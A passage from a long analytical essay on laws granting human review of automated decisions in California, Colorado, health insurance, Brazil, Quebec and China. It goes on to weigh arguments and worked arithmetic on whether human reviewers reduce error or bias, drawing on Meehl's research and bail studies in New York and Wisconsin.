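| Security, fraud and safety | An exception to the opt-out | No separate exception |

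The draft rules would have sent a dismissed worker's appeal to someone who understood what losing the job meant, but the final rules send it to someone who understands the software. Knowledge of the software is probably more useful for finding its mistakes, while understanding what the job loss means is probably more useful for judging whether the worker has a good reason to be treated as an exception.

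The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) shows that the agency also deleted wording about evaluating the need for human involvement, though businesses must still assess the risks of these systems. A business now "may consider" policies and training to make sure that the software works and does not discriminate.

CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, had argued that the draft exceeded the agency's authority and that the opt-out should apply only where no human was involved. Other business groups complained that the draft's definition could cover nearly all common business software, including spreadsheets and calculators, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to be careful not to stifle the industry.

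The complaint about spreadsheets was weak because the draft already dealt with them. It did not cover a manager who used a spreadsheet to add up colleagues' evaluations, but it did cover a business that used one to identify traits its best managers shared and then promoted junior staff with those traits. The argument about human involvement was better, because the draft would have applied the same opt-out whether a careful manager gave a score a lot of weight or no manager was involved.

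The agency published the narrower version in May 2025, and consumer and labour groups objected at once. In a joint letter, EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, and its allies wrote that an employer could "self-certify" its way out of the rules, since "even a modicum of human involvement" would exempt a system. Consumer Watchdog feared that companies would have people monitor the software "in name only". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted a lobbyist for the California Federation of Labor Unions as saying that such tools could completely outsource human decisions with little oversight.

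"Modicum" is an exaggeration, since a person who glances at the output does not meet the three conditions. The point about self-certification is stronger, because a business that wrongly believes its managers meet the test will send no notices, and the people affected will have no reason to suspect they should have received one. The board adopted the rules unanimously on 24 July 2025, without further significant changes. By then both sides were unhappy, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated Tech, Cyber Rules* (2025).

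### Dismissal by software

California's legislature tried to give workers firmer protections in 2025 by passing SB 7, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, or to shut a contractor out of a platform. An employer that relied primarily on the system's output would have needed a person to review the output and gather other evidence, such as supervisors' evaluations and the worker's personnel file.

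Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. He objected that it required notices even from businesses using harmless tools and restricted employers too broadly, and he wanted to see first how far the privacy agency's new rules addressed the problem. Those rules protect workers less than SB 7 would have when a manager reviews a productivity score and other records and then follows the score. The employer has then shown human involvement, so the worker can neither opt out nor appeal. SB 7 would have regulated how the manager gathered the evidence.

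### Colorado: review after a bad outcome

Colorado's law, unlike California's, can apply even when a person makes the final decision with great care. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, covers software that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. A customer whom a German bank advisor turned down after seeing a red light and reviewing the file thoroughly would have a right to review under Colorado's rule but not under California's.

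The act covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services and benefits. An organisation must give notice that it uses the software. If the outcome is bad for the person, the organisation has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. The person can have wrong data corrected and ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration".

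The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, and know the software's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind the output. Unlike California's definition, the act also requires the reviewer to consider the relevant primary evidence available, such as pay slips instead of an income score, and not to "default to the system output".

Primary evidence is more valuable than a ban on defaulting to the software's output, because a reviewer who looks only at the software's inputs can find few mistakes that the software could not. The ban is hard to enforce because frequent agreement with the software does not prove that reviewers are defaulting to it, and the act does not expressly require organisations to record reviewers' reasons. Organisations must keep, for three years, enough records to show compliance, but the act's examples are version numbers,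 change logs and documentation of fixes.

The organisation has to provide review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. Suppose a lender makes $10 on a small instalment loan and a review costs $40 of staff time. The lender could argue that reviewing refusals of such loans is never commercially reasonable, even though lenders are most likely to fully automate decisions on these loans. The attorney general has to adopt rules on the review right by 1 January 2027 and could settle the question in them.

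Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, organisations usually get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, unless they broke the act knowingly or repeatedly. Insurers that comply with Colorado's separate law on algorithms count as complying with this one. Many healthcare organisations are exempt from most of the act, except as employers.

The act contains no opt-out, but Colorado's general privacy law, in force since 2023, lets consumers opt out of profiling used in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A company can refuse the opt-out if a human meaningfully considers the data and can change the outcome. The privacy law does not protect people as employees or job applicants, who can get a review under the new act but cannot opt out of the software's use.

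### The law Colorado abandoned

SB 26-189 replaced SB 24-205, a 2024 act that never took effect. The earlier act would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Organisations using such systems would also have needed risk-management programmes and yearly impact assessments. The new act drops both, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. The earlier act would have given people an appeal with human review "if technically feasible". The new act instead makes human review conditional on commercial reasonableness, which weakens the right because having a person read a file is nearly always technically feasible.

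Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, another law firm's account, traces the replacement to years of negotiation between people who wanted more regulation and people worried about its cost. Many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. The new act leaves discrimination to the state's existing laws, under which courts will divide the blame between the software's developer and its user. This may matter more for bias than the right to review does. An impact assessment could have shown that the software refuses one group twice as often as another, which a reviewer cannot tell from a single case.

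In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In it he named Colorado's 2024 act and objected that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. An executive order cannot override a state law. Overriding one takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In July 2025 the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.

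xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, already had a legal challenge pending when Polis signed the replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that the case might still delay the start date. The replacement removed the duty that had drawn the federal objection, though it still requires companies to explain their decisions.

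### Clinicians and health insurance refusals

Some states have banned automated refusals in health insurance. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, responded to reports that insurers were using software to refuse claims in bulk. Under the law, insurers may use AI to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software must not base its assessment solely on data about groups of patients.

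Patients do not have to ask for this review, or even know that software was involved. The ban deliberately covers only refusals, so an insurer may let software approve a treatment without a clinician. Whether wrongful refusals fall depends on how much time the doctor spends on each file.

Other states have drawn the line in different places:

- In Nebraska, an AI algorithm may not be the *sole* basis for refusing care as medically unnecessary.
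- Arizona requires the insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually and to exercise independent medical judgement.
- Texas forbids the firms that review treatment requests to use an automated system to make a refusal even partly, though they may use one for administrative support and fraud detection.

Under Nebraska's wording, a doctor's cursory look in addition to the algorithm's answer may be enough. Texas's rule is much stricter, but if the software is good, it could keep accurate advice from the doctor making the decision. None of these laws protects everyone with private insurance, because federal law generally prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves. Most American workers with job-based insurance are in such plans.

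### Brazil, Quebec and China

Brazil's data protection law lets people request review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, but it does not require a human reviewer. The law, passed in 2018, originally specified review "by a natural person". President Michel Temer removed those words by decree in December 2018, before the law took effect. In 2019 Congress tried to restore the human reviewer, subject to regulations that would take account of a company's size and the volume of its data. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the provision, and the veto stood. He argued that the requirement would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would harm credit risk analysis.

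A Brazilian company can therefore use software to handle a request for review. If the original program refused someone because of a payment record that belonged to somebody else, correcting the record and running the program again will fix the mistake cheaply and in the same way for everyone. Running the program again will not help the German husband with the severance payment, because it would still treat him as having no income.

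Since September 2023, Quebec has required businesses that make a decision exclusively by automated means to tell the person so no later than when they announce the decision. On request, the business must explain the reasons and the main factors behind the decision. It must also let the person present observations to a member of staff "in a position to review the decision", though the law does not expressly require that employee to reconsider it. The law covers these decisions regardless of their significance, so it applies to the refusal of a store discount as well as a mortgage.

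China has the simplest opt-out of the three. Under Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and can refuse to let an organisation decide solely by automated means. The article has no exceptions for contracts, consent or accurate software. It also does not specify how much a human must do, so an organisation could try to comply with a refusal by having an employee sign off on the software's answer.

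The last column below gives the main lawful ways for an organisation to use software without providing the right.

| Law | Trigger | Form of the right | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations | Software replaces the human in a significant decision | Opt-out in advance | Real human involvement; offering an appeal to a human; hiring, admission, work-allocation and pay software that works and does not discriminate unlawfully |
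| Colorado SB 26-189 | Software materially influences a decision with an adverse outcome | Human review afterwards | Review is not commercially reasonable; exempt sectors |
| Colorado privacy law | Profiling for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Opt-out | A human considers the data and can change the outcome; the person is an employee or job applicant |
| California SB 1120 | Refusing, delaying or modifying care as medically unnecessary | Automatic: a clinician must decide | Software may approve care; self-funded employer plans |
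| Nebraska | The same kind of refusal | Ban on an algorithm as the sole basis | Any further basis for the decision; self-funded employer plans |
| Arizona | The same kind of refusal | Automatic: individual review by the medical director | Software may advise; self-funded employer plans |
| Texas | An adverse decision on a treatment request | Ban on automated refusals, even in part | Administrative support and fraud detection; self-funded employer plans |
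| Brazil | Solely automated decision affecting a person's interests | Review on request | Software may carry out the review |
| Quebec | Exclusively automated decision of any importance | Chance to put one's case to an employee who can review it | A human takes part in the decision |
| China | Solely automated decision with a major effect | Explanation and opt-out | A human takes part in the decision |

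## The argument for removing humans, and the arithmetic behind it

Almost every law in the table above applies whether or not human reviewers improve the decisions. The law professors Orly Lobel and Aziz Huq think lawmakers should first compare the software's decisions with people's.

Lobel wants the law to recognise automation rights. Where AI outperforms people, a person could demand that an organisation use it, the organisation would have a duty to do so, and the law would sometimes forbid people to intervene. Lobel (2023), in *The Law of AI for Good*, had already proposed keeping humans out of the loop when they would "bring error and bias". Her model is aviation, where aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. She also agreed with Governor Newsom's veto of a 2023 bill that would have required human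 safety operators in California's self-driving trucks. Since 2025, however, bills requiring a human in the loop in particular sectors have become a significant trend in American legislatures, according to Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*.

The clearing of old criminal records, also on Lobel's list, is a more relevant example than flying or driving because it involves decisions about people. The law professor Colleen Chien wants to move the administrative burden from the person with the record to the state and its software. Automation could help even if the software decided no better than a clerk, because it would reach eligible people who never apply.

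Lobel thinks that critics of AI apply a double standard, judging software against perfection instead of against the people who do the job now. She complains of headlines about a radiology algorithm that did slightly worse than two highly trained radiologists, when most patients will never have two such specialists look at their scan. To avoid the double standard, Lobel would compare machines and humans on six points:

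- how well they achieve the desired outcome, including accuracy, consistency, safety and speed
- how many people they can serve, and who gets access
- how opaque their decisions are, and how well anyone can explain them
- how easily people can trace and detect their failures
- how much they are likely to learn and improve
- which liability rules apply to them

Lobel, in *The Case for Automation Rights*, adds a seventh point, the protection of rights such as equality and privacy.

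The comparison is fair, but it leaves out the arrangement that a right to human review creates, in which software decides and a person may then change the result. That arrangement can do better or worse than either the software or the person alone. Lobel herself cites a study by Amit Haim, who found that algorithmic tools improved the work of caseworkers investigating child abuse and neglect. Because the tools assisted the caseworkers, the finding supports giving people software but does not show that the software would do better without them.

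### Five premises

Huq starts from the US courts' view that the Constitution does not entitle anyone to a correct decision, only to a procedure that keeps the risk of error acceptably low over all cases. He argues that for tasks either a person or a machine can do, the machine will often make fewer wrongful refusals and fewer wrongful grants. Adding a human then helps only if that person can find the machine's mistakes without making as many new ones, and he sees no reason to assume that they can.

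The full case for removing humans has five premises, which need different kinds of evidence.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The software makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces | Comparisons of both on the same cases, where the right answer later becomes known |
| A human with the power to change the software's output makes the results worse | Records of overrides, experiments on people who check machine advice, and trials of software with and without a reviewer |
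| The same is true of bias | Error rates or outcome rates for each group, before and after review |
| No other role for a human would do better | Trials of different ways of dividing the work |
| Accuracy and equal treatment are what the right should serve | Mainly moral and legal argument, though surveys can show what else people want from a human |

Evidence that software is more accurate than a person does not show that the person cannot improve its results, because the person may have information about a particular case that the software lacks. The German bank advisor who knew about the husband's severance payment did not have to be better than the software at judging borrowers in general.

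In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) ran a similar test with AI models in place of people. Three models answered 150 competition mathematics questions, and each model's most common answer stood unless enough answers from a second method agreed on a different one. When the second method was writing and running computer programs, it corrected more answers than it made wrong. When a less accurate model checked a more accurate one, it made more answers wrong than it corrected unless at least seven of its eight attempts agreed, though these differences were small enough to be chance. Human reviewers may behave differently, but the results suggest that a weaker checker does the least damage by intervening rarely.

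According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), research shows that people sometimes override accurate or fair outputs and sometimes catch real errors. Critics also point out that nobody has reliably combined people and software so that the pair does better than both the person alone and the software alone. But someone defending a right to have a person check a lender's software only has to show that the pair does better than the software alone.

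### Decisions without a right answer

The argument assumes that a decision can be correct or mistaken. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, deny this for many decisions about people. There is a correct answer to whether a defendant committed a crime, but not to how long the sentence should be, because that depends on what punishment is for. Software can estimate the chance that the defendant will reoffend, but it cannot determine how much that chance should matter. A court that concentrates on the estimate replaces a judgement about what the person deserves with a prediction.

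They argue that even the prediction is hard to check, because the sentence affects the outcome. Whether someone reoffends depends partly on what happens to them in prison, including any education or training, and on the opportunities they have after release. They make a related point about college admissions. Using only grades and test scores might be the most consistent method, but a college may also want a mix of interests and backgrounds, and to make an exception for an unusual applicant.

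Huq largely accepts this. He writes that machines are unsuitable for decisions with a moral component, or where there is too little data or no measurable outcome to predict. The accuracy argument therefore covers a narrower set of questions, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a claimant meets the conditions for a benefit. Critics of human review can add that people may make the moral judgement once, for everybody, when they set the rules and the threshold. If an official makes it again in each case, the outcome again depends on which reviewer a person gets. This reply is good for loans and benefits but weaker for sentencing, where a judge may have to consider circumstances that no one thought to list in advance.

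Sentencing is one of Huq's main examples of the harm that human discretion can do. US federal judges had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then increased sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This is evidence about inconsistency and bias, not accuracy, because there is no list of correct sentences to compare the judges' sentences with.

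Solove and Matsumi also doubt that consistency is always an advantage. People's biases vary in kind and degree, while software can apply one bias to everyone. A Finnish speaker turned down by one prejudiced loan officer could try another bank, but he would get the same low score at every lender that used the same scoring service. Huq answers that an organisation can correct software centrally, whereas the prejudices of hundreds of officials are hard to correct. The Finnish tribunal's order led to a central correction, but only because one man had complained.

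### When a reviewer reduces error

For decisions that do have a right answer, three numbers determine whether a reviewer helps:

- *e*, the software's error rate
- *c*, the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects
- *f*, the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils

After review, the errors that remain are the ones the reviewer missed, *e*(1 − *c*), plus the ones the reviewer added, (1 − *e*)*f*. The new error rate is

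*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if *ce* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. The left side is the share of all decisions that the reviewer rightly reverses, and the right side is the share that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Review therefore reduces error only if more than half of the reversals are right. (That is for yes-or-no decisions. When there are more than two possible answers, as in Ma and Zhang's mathematics questions, a reviewer can also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves the error rate unchanged.)

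Suppose that software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1,000 of them wrong. A human reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong decisions but also reverses 10% of the right ones. Review then removes 400 errors and introduces 900, so the total rises to 1,500. The reviewer does much better than guessing, since they are four times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one, but review still adds errors because the software makes nine right decisions for every wrong one. Review would reduce errors only if the reviewer reversed fewer than 400 of the 9,000 right decisions, or about 4.4%.

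Better software requires a more careful reviewer. Throughout the table, the reviewer is assumed to correct 40% of the errors.

| Software's error rate | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Errors corrected | Break-even *f* | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to reverse a wrong decision than a right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 10% | More than 4 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 4.4% | More than 9 |
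| 5% | 500 | 200 | 2.1% | More than 19 |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 0.8% | More than 49 |

The last column applies no matter what share of the errors the reviewer corrects. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who wrongly overturns 1% of its correct decisions adds more errors than they remove unless they correct at least about half of its mistakes.

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of the errors as the software improves, because the easy mistakes disappear first. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, found something like this in face recognition. They took pairs of photographs that commercial systems would wrongly match and asked 801 people, without training them, whether each pair showed the same person. The reviewers caught some false matches, but they were less likely to catch those that survived stricter security settings,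 which require a closer resemblance and so produce fewer false matches. Two strangers who look alike enough to pass a strict setting are hard for people to tell apart too. The researchers chose the hardest pairs at each setting, so ordinary reviewers might do better on a typical false match. In the bottom row of the table, if the reviewer caught only 20% of the errors, the break-even *f* would halve to 0.4%.

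The same arithmetic can favour even a poor reviewer when the software is bad. Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused people of unemployment fraud in about 85% of the 40,195 claims it flagged from 2013 to 2015, according to Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, a short version of Huq's argument. Of every 100 people flagged, about 85 were innocent and 15 had committed fraud. A reviewer who cleared only 20 of the 85 innocent people, and wrongly cleared all 15 others, would still have reduced the errors from 85 to 80.

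*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily the reviewer calls an output wrong. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical of the software changes only how readily they object, so they will correct more errors but also spoil more correct decisions. Telling them to trust it more has the opposite effect. To raise *c* without raising *f*, an organisation has to make wrong decisions easier to recognise, for example by giving the reviewer documents that the software never had.

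### An appeal for people who were refused

Under many of these laws, only people who were refused ask for a review. This seems to avoid the problem, since the reviewer sees only people who may have been wrongly refused.

Huq tests the idea on a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake, and the error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq asks what happens when people whom the software rightly refused, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors, also appeal. Reviewers have no easy way to tell the two groups apart. He also expects wealth, knowledge and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case.

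He gives no figures, so this example uses invented ones. Software refuses 2,000 people, 200 of them wrongly. Eighty of the wrongly refused appeal, as do 360 of the rightly refused. The reviewers are reasonably good, granting 75% of the deserving appeals and 20% of the undeserving ones.

| | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refused by the software | 200 | 1,800 |
| Appeal | 80 | 360 |
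| Win the appeal | 60 | 72 |

The reviewers correct 60 errors and make 72 new ones, so total errors rise by 12. Wrongly refused people are twice as likely to appeal and nearly four times as likely to win, but there are nine times as many rightly refused people. Wrongful refusals, which the right to appeal exists to correct, still fall from 200 to 140.

The result also depends heavily on who appeals. If 300 of the rightly refused had appealed instead of 360, reviewers would have made 60 new errors and the total number of errors would have stayed the same. Huq is right that undeserving people will appeal, but review can reduce error even if they are most of the appellants. The effect depends on how many of them appeal and how often reviewers believe them.

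Huq considers a narrower right, under which only people who missed the threshold by a small margin could appeal. This should improve the odds, because software is usually least reliable near its threshold. He is still sceptical. Where the law lists in advance the facts that count, as a speed limit does, he thinks an applicant's further reasons cannot change the answer. But officials still have to apply a fixed rule to true facts. Catherine Taylor, for example, needed someone to notice that the background check was wrong.

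Huq's stronger objection is that correcting one file leaves the faulty system in place, and may even delay a repair that would help everyone. He allows that an agency could use appeals to find such faults. Ten complaints about the same background check in a month, for example, would be a good reason to examine it. But the agency would have to look for patterns in its appeals, and a duty to reconsider individual cases does not by itself require that.

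### Weighing the two errors

Counting total errors treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant as equally bad. In the appeals example, review corrects 60 wrongful refusals but adds 72 wrongful grants, so it is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than 1.2 times as bad as a wrongful grant.

The lender in the first section, whose figures are invented, earned €10 on a good loan and lost €90 on a bad one. Its appeals bring in €600 from the 60 good customers and lose €6,480 on 72 bad loans. Suppose reviewers perform identically at a welfare office, which might think that leaving a qualified family without money is as bad as making five improper payments. The 60 corrections would then prevent as much harm as 300 improper payments would cause, while the new errors would add 72 improper payments, so the office should keep the appeal and perhaps encourage more people to use it.

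Criminal courts deliberately weigh errors unequally. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt lets some guilty people go free so that fewer innocent people are convicted. Huq points out that errors in a person's favor also do harm, since wrongly releasing a defendant can lead to a violent crime, and money paid to someone who does not qualify might have gone to someone in need. Anyone who says that review makes decisions worse therefore has to state how many errors of each kind it adds or removes and how much each kind matters.

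Review also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads financial documents, and the same reasoning applies to decisions about people. Review is worthwhile when the software's chance of being wrong is greater than the chance of an error remaining after review, plus the cost of the review divided by the cost of a mistake. Suppose a review costs €10 and leaves 5% of decisions wrong. If a mistake costs €1,000, review is worthwhile when the software has more than a 6% chance of being wrong. If a mistake costs €50, the threshold is 25%. A right to review that covers a store discount as well as a mortgage, as Quebec's does, will include many reviews that are not worthwhile by this rule.

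### Review and gaps between groups

Review can reduce the number of errors and still introduce bias. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its final exams because of the pandemic and estimated the grades of about 175,000 students, partly from data about earlier exams and the students' schools. Psyche argues that if individual students could appeal against such grades, richer families would be better able to do so. Some would win higher grades their children had not earned, and deserving students from poorer families would keep grades that were too low.

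Appeals can create a gap between groups even when every successful appeal is deserved. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 qualified applicants, and software wrongly refuses 200 in each group. In Group A, 150 of the 200 appeal, and in Group B only 75 do. If reviewers grant two-thirds of the appeals from each group, they correct half of the wrongful refusals in Group A and a quarter of those in Group B.

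| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals by the software | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Wrongful refusals after appeals | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Chance that a qualified person ends up refused | 10% | 15% | 12.5% |

Total error falls as long as the reviewers make fewer than 150 wrongful grants. But the software had wrongly refused both groups at the same rate, and after the appeals a qualified person in Group B is 50% more likely to be refused than one in Group A. Review has therefore introduced bias as measured by error rates, even though the reviewers treated similar cases alike. The whole gap comes from who appealed.

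Abolishing the appeal would not necessarily be fairer, because it would close the gap by refusing another 100 qualified people in Group A and 50 in Group B. For loans and benefits without a fixed budget, Group B is better off with the appeal, even though it helps Group A more. But university places are limited, so a student who wins a higher grade on appeal may take a place from someone who did not appeal.

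Review can also remove a gap between groups. If the software had wrongly refused 200 people in Group A and 300 in Group B, and reviewers had corrected a quarter of the errors in Group A and half of those in Group B, each group would be left with 150 wrongful refusals. The total would fall from 500 to 300, but it also fell in the example where review opened a gap. An organisation would therefore have to count wrongful refusals in each group, before and after review, to tell the two cases apart.

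## Comparisons of human judgement and statistical prediction

Psychologists were comparing human predictions with those of formulas decades before lenders and courts bought software. In 1954 the American clinical psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which examined whether trained professionals predict behaviour better than a formula that uses data on the same people. He found about 20 studies, on questions such as who would finish a training course or break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better.

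Meehl compared two ways of combining facts. In the clinical method, a person thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the mechanical method, an equation or fixed rule combines them. Both methods can use facts that come from people, so a psychiatrist's rating of a patient can be a number in the equation.

Statistical formulas usually predict at least as accurately as professionals, though their advantage is often small. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) compared the two in 136 studies. Formulas did better in 64, professionals did better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.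 Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and professionals were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%.

The eight exceptions had no field or profession in common. Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the professionals having more information than the formula. The German bank advisor had the same advantage when he knew about the severance payment. But more information did not reliably help, since professionals in the 2000 meta-analysis fell further behind the formula when they had interviewed the person.

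One likely reason is that people are good at collecting facts but bad at weighing many of them consistently. Judges, for instance, say they consider a wide range of factors when they set bail. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports an experiment in which a simple two-factor rule best described how three-quarters of the participants decided.

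### New York bail decisions

Many of the early studies concerned predictions that anyone could check later, but bail decisions are harder to evaluate. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and only the defendants who go home can miss a court date or commit a new crime, so nobody can observe what the jailed ones would have done. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which outcomes are known only for people who received one of the possible decisions. It also affects lending. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls working as a student for a company that wanted software to make small loans. He could check the software's refusals against the repayment records of people whom loan officers had approved, but when the software approved someone the officers had refused, he had no repayment record to check.

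Jailed defendants may differ from released defendants with similar records, because a judge may have jailed someone over a fact missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo. It can therefore be wrong to assume that the jailed defendants would have behaved like the released ones.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used about 555,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained a machine-learning model on the released defendants, giving it only information that the judges had at the bail hearing. They then relied on the fact that judges saw similar mixes of defendants, because cases were assigned more or less at random, but some judges released many more people than others.

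In a hypothetical example, a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 15 miss their court date, and a strict judge releases 70, of whom 10 miss theirs. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and have the model choose 20 of them to jail. If 8 of those 20 missed court, then 7 of the remaining 70 did, compared with 10 of the 70 released by the strict judge. The outcomes for all 90 are known because the lenient judge released them all.

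This method can only test the model as a stricter version of a lenient judge. To simulate a model that decides every case, the researchers had to estimate outcomes for defendants whom even the lenient judges had jailed, so they repeated the simulation under several assumptions about information the judges might have had that was missing from the data.

In the simulation, the model could either reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. The judges made their largest mistakes with the most dangerous defendants. They released nearly half of the 1% whom the model considered riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed court. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from all levels of risk, rather than concentrating on the riskiest.

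Judges seem to have given too much weight to the current charge. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the charge was minor, and they treated low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, also did better than they did. It had learned their general habits, including the bad ones, but applied them consistently. This supports the idea that part of human error is inconsistency, which a formula removes even if it uses no information the person lacks.

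### What the simulation assumes about judges

Releasing a risky defendant is a mistake only if the judge was trying to avoid that risk. Sentencing also serves other aims, so Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail, where New York law restricted judges to a narrow question about what the defendant would do if released. They found that the algorithm's gains over judges remained even if judges had been trying to spare people with jobs or families.

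Rambachan (2024) analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, as Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reported. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, letting a model make only the decisions in which judges made these mistakes was better than leaving every decision to the judges. Letting it make all the decisions was better or worse depending on how one weighs crime against detention. This favours selective replacement, a much narrower conclusion than the headline figures suggest.

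The simulation also assumes that defendants would behave the same way whether a person or a program released them, and that courts would always follow the model. Later studies of judges who override risk scores give reason to doubt the second assumption.

Kleinberg and colleagues found that the model could reduce crime while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants. But a racial gap can remain among defendants who pose the same risk. In other estimates from New York City, a sophisticated algorithm that was never trained on race still recommended release less often for Black defendants than for white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave.

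### A judge who did better than the formula

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, made better decisions than a formula. The study covered 1,891 cases in which the judge either released the arrested person on a signature or demanded cash bail. The formula, the Public Safety Assessment, produced a recommendation in every case based on the person's age and criminal history. The researchers showed the recommendation to the judge in a random half of the cases, and the other half allows a comparison between the judge alone and the formula alone.

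In 284 of the 943 cases in that second half, the judge's decision differed from the formula's recommendation. In 195 of these, the formula recommended cash bail and the judge released the person on a signature, so the outcome is known. In the other 89, the judge demanded cash bail and the formula did not recommend it, so nobody knows what would have happened without it. D'Amour explains that such cases should be handled by calculating the result under both extreme assumptions, which gives a range instead of a single figure.

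A simplified version of the calculation shows how this can still produce a clear answer. Assume that all 89 people would have behaved well, which is the assumption most favourable to the formula. The judge then made 89 mistakes that the formula would have avoided. If a quarter of the 195 people misbehaved, the judge was also wrong about those 49, for a total of 138 mistakes, while the formula was wrong about the other 146. Even on this assumption, the formula does worse if no more than about 27% of the 195 misbehaved. Across the whole trial, 5% of people committed a new violent crime, 18% missed a court date and 25% committed some new crime. For violent crime, the formula would therefore do worse unless the people it would have held were more than five times as likely as average to commit one.

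The full analysis gave the same result. The formula's main fault was demanding unnecessary cash bail, particularly from non-white people. When the outcome was violent crime, the judge did better than the formula if unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a wrongful release. When the outcome was missed court dates, the judge did better if it is at least 1.63 times as bad. Below those values the data could not show which was better, and the formula did not do better at any value.

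This does not contradict the New York result, because the two studies tested different software. The New York study used a new model built from hundreds of thousands of local cases. The Wisconsin formula used simple point scores, which a separate set of rules turned into a recommendation based on how much risk the county would tolerate. A county that tolerates very little risk will get harsh recommendations even if the scores rank people's risk accurately. The Wisconsin analysis also used interim data.

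Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to decide. Its decisions also imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge's did. But the researchers only described the task to the model and did not train it on any outcomes, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It had scored more than a million people when Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared it with people who had no legal training. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The descriptions included facts such as age, sex and previous offences, but not race. The participants predicted whether each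 defendant would reoffend within two years.

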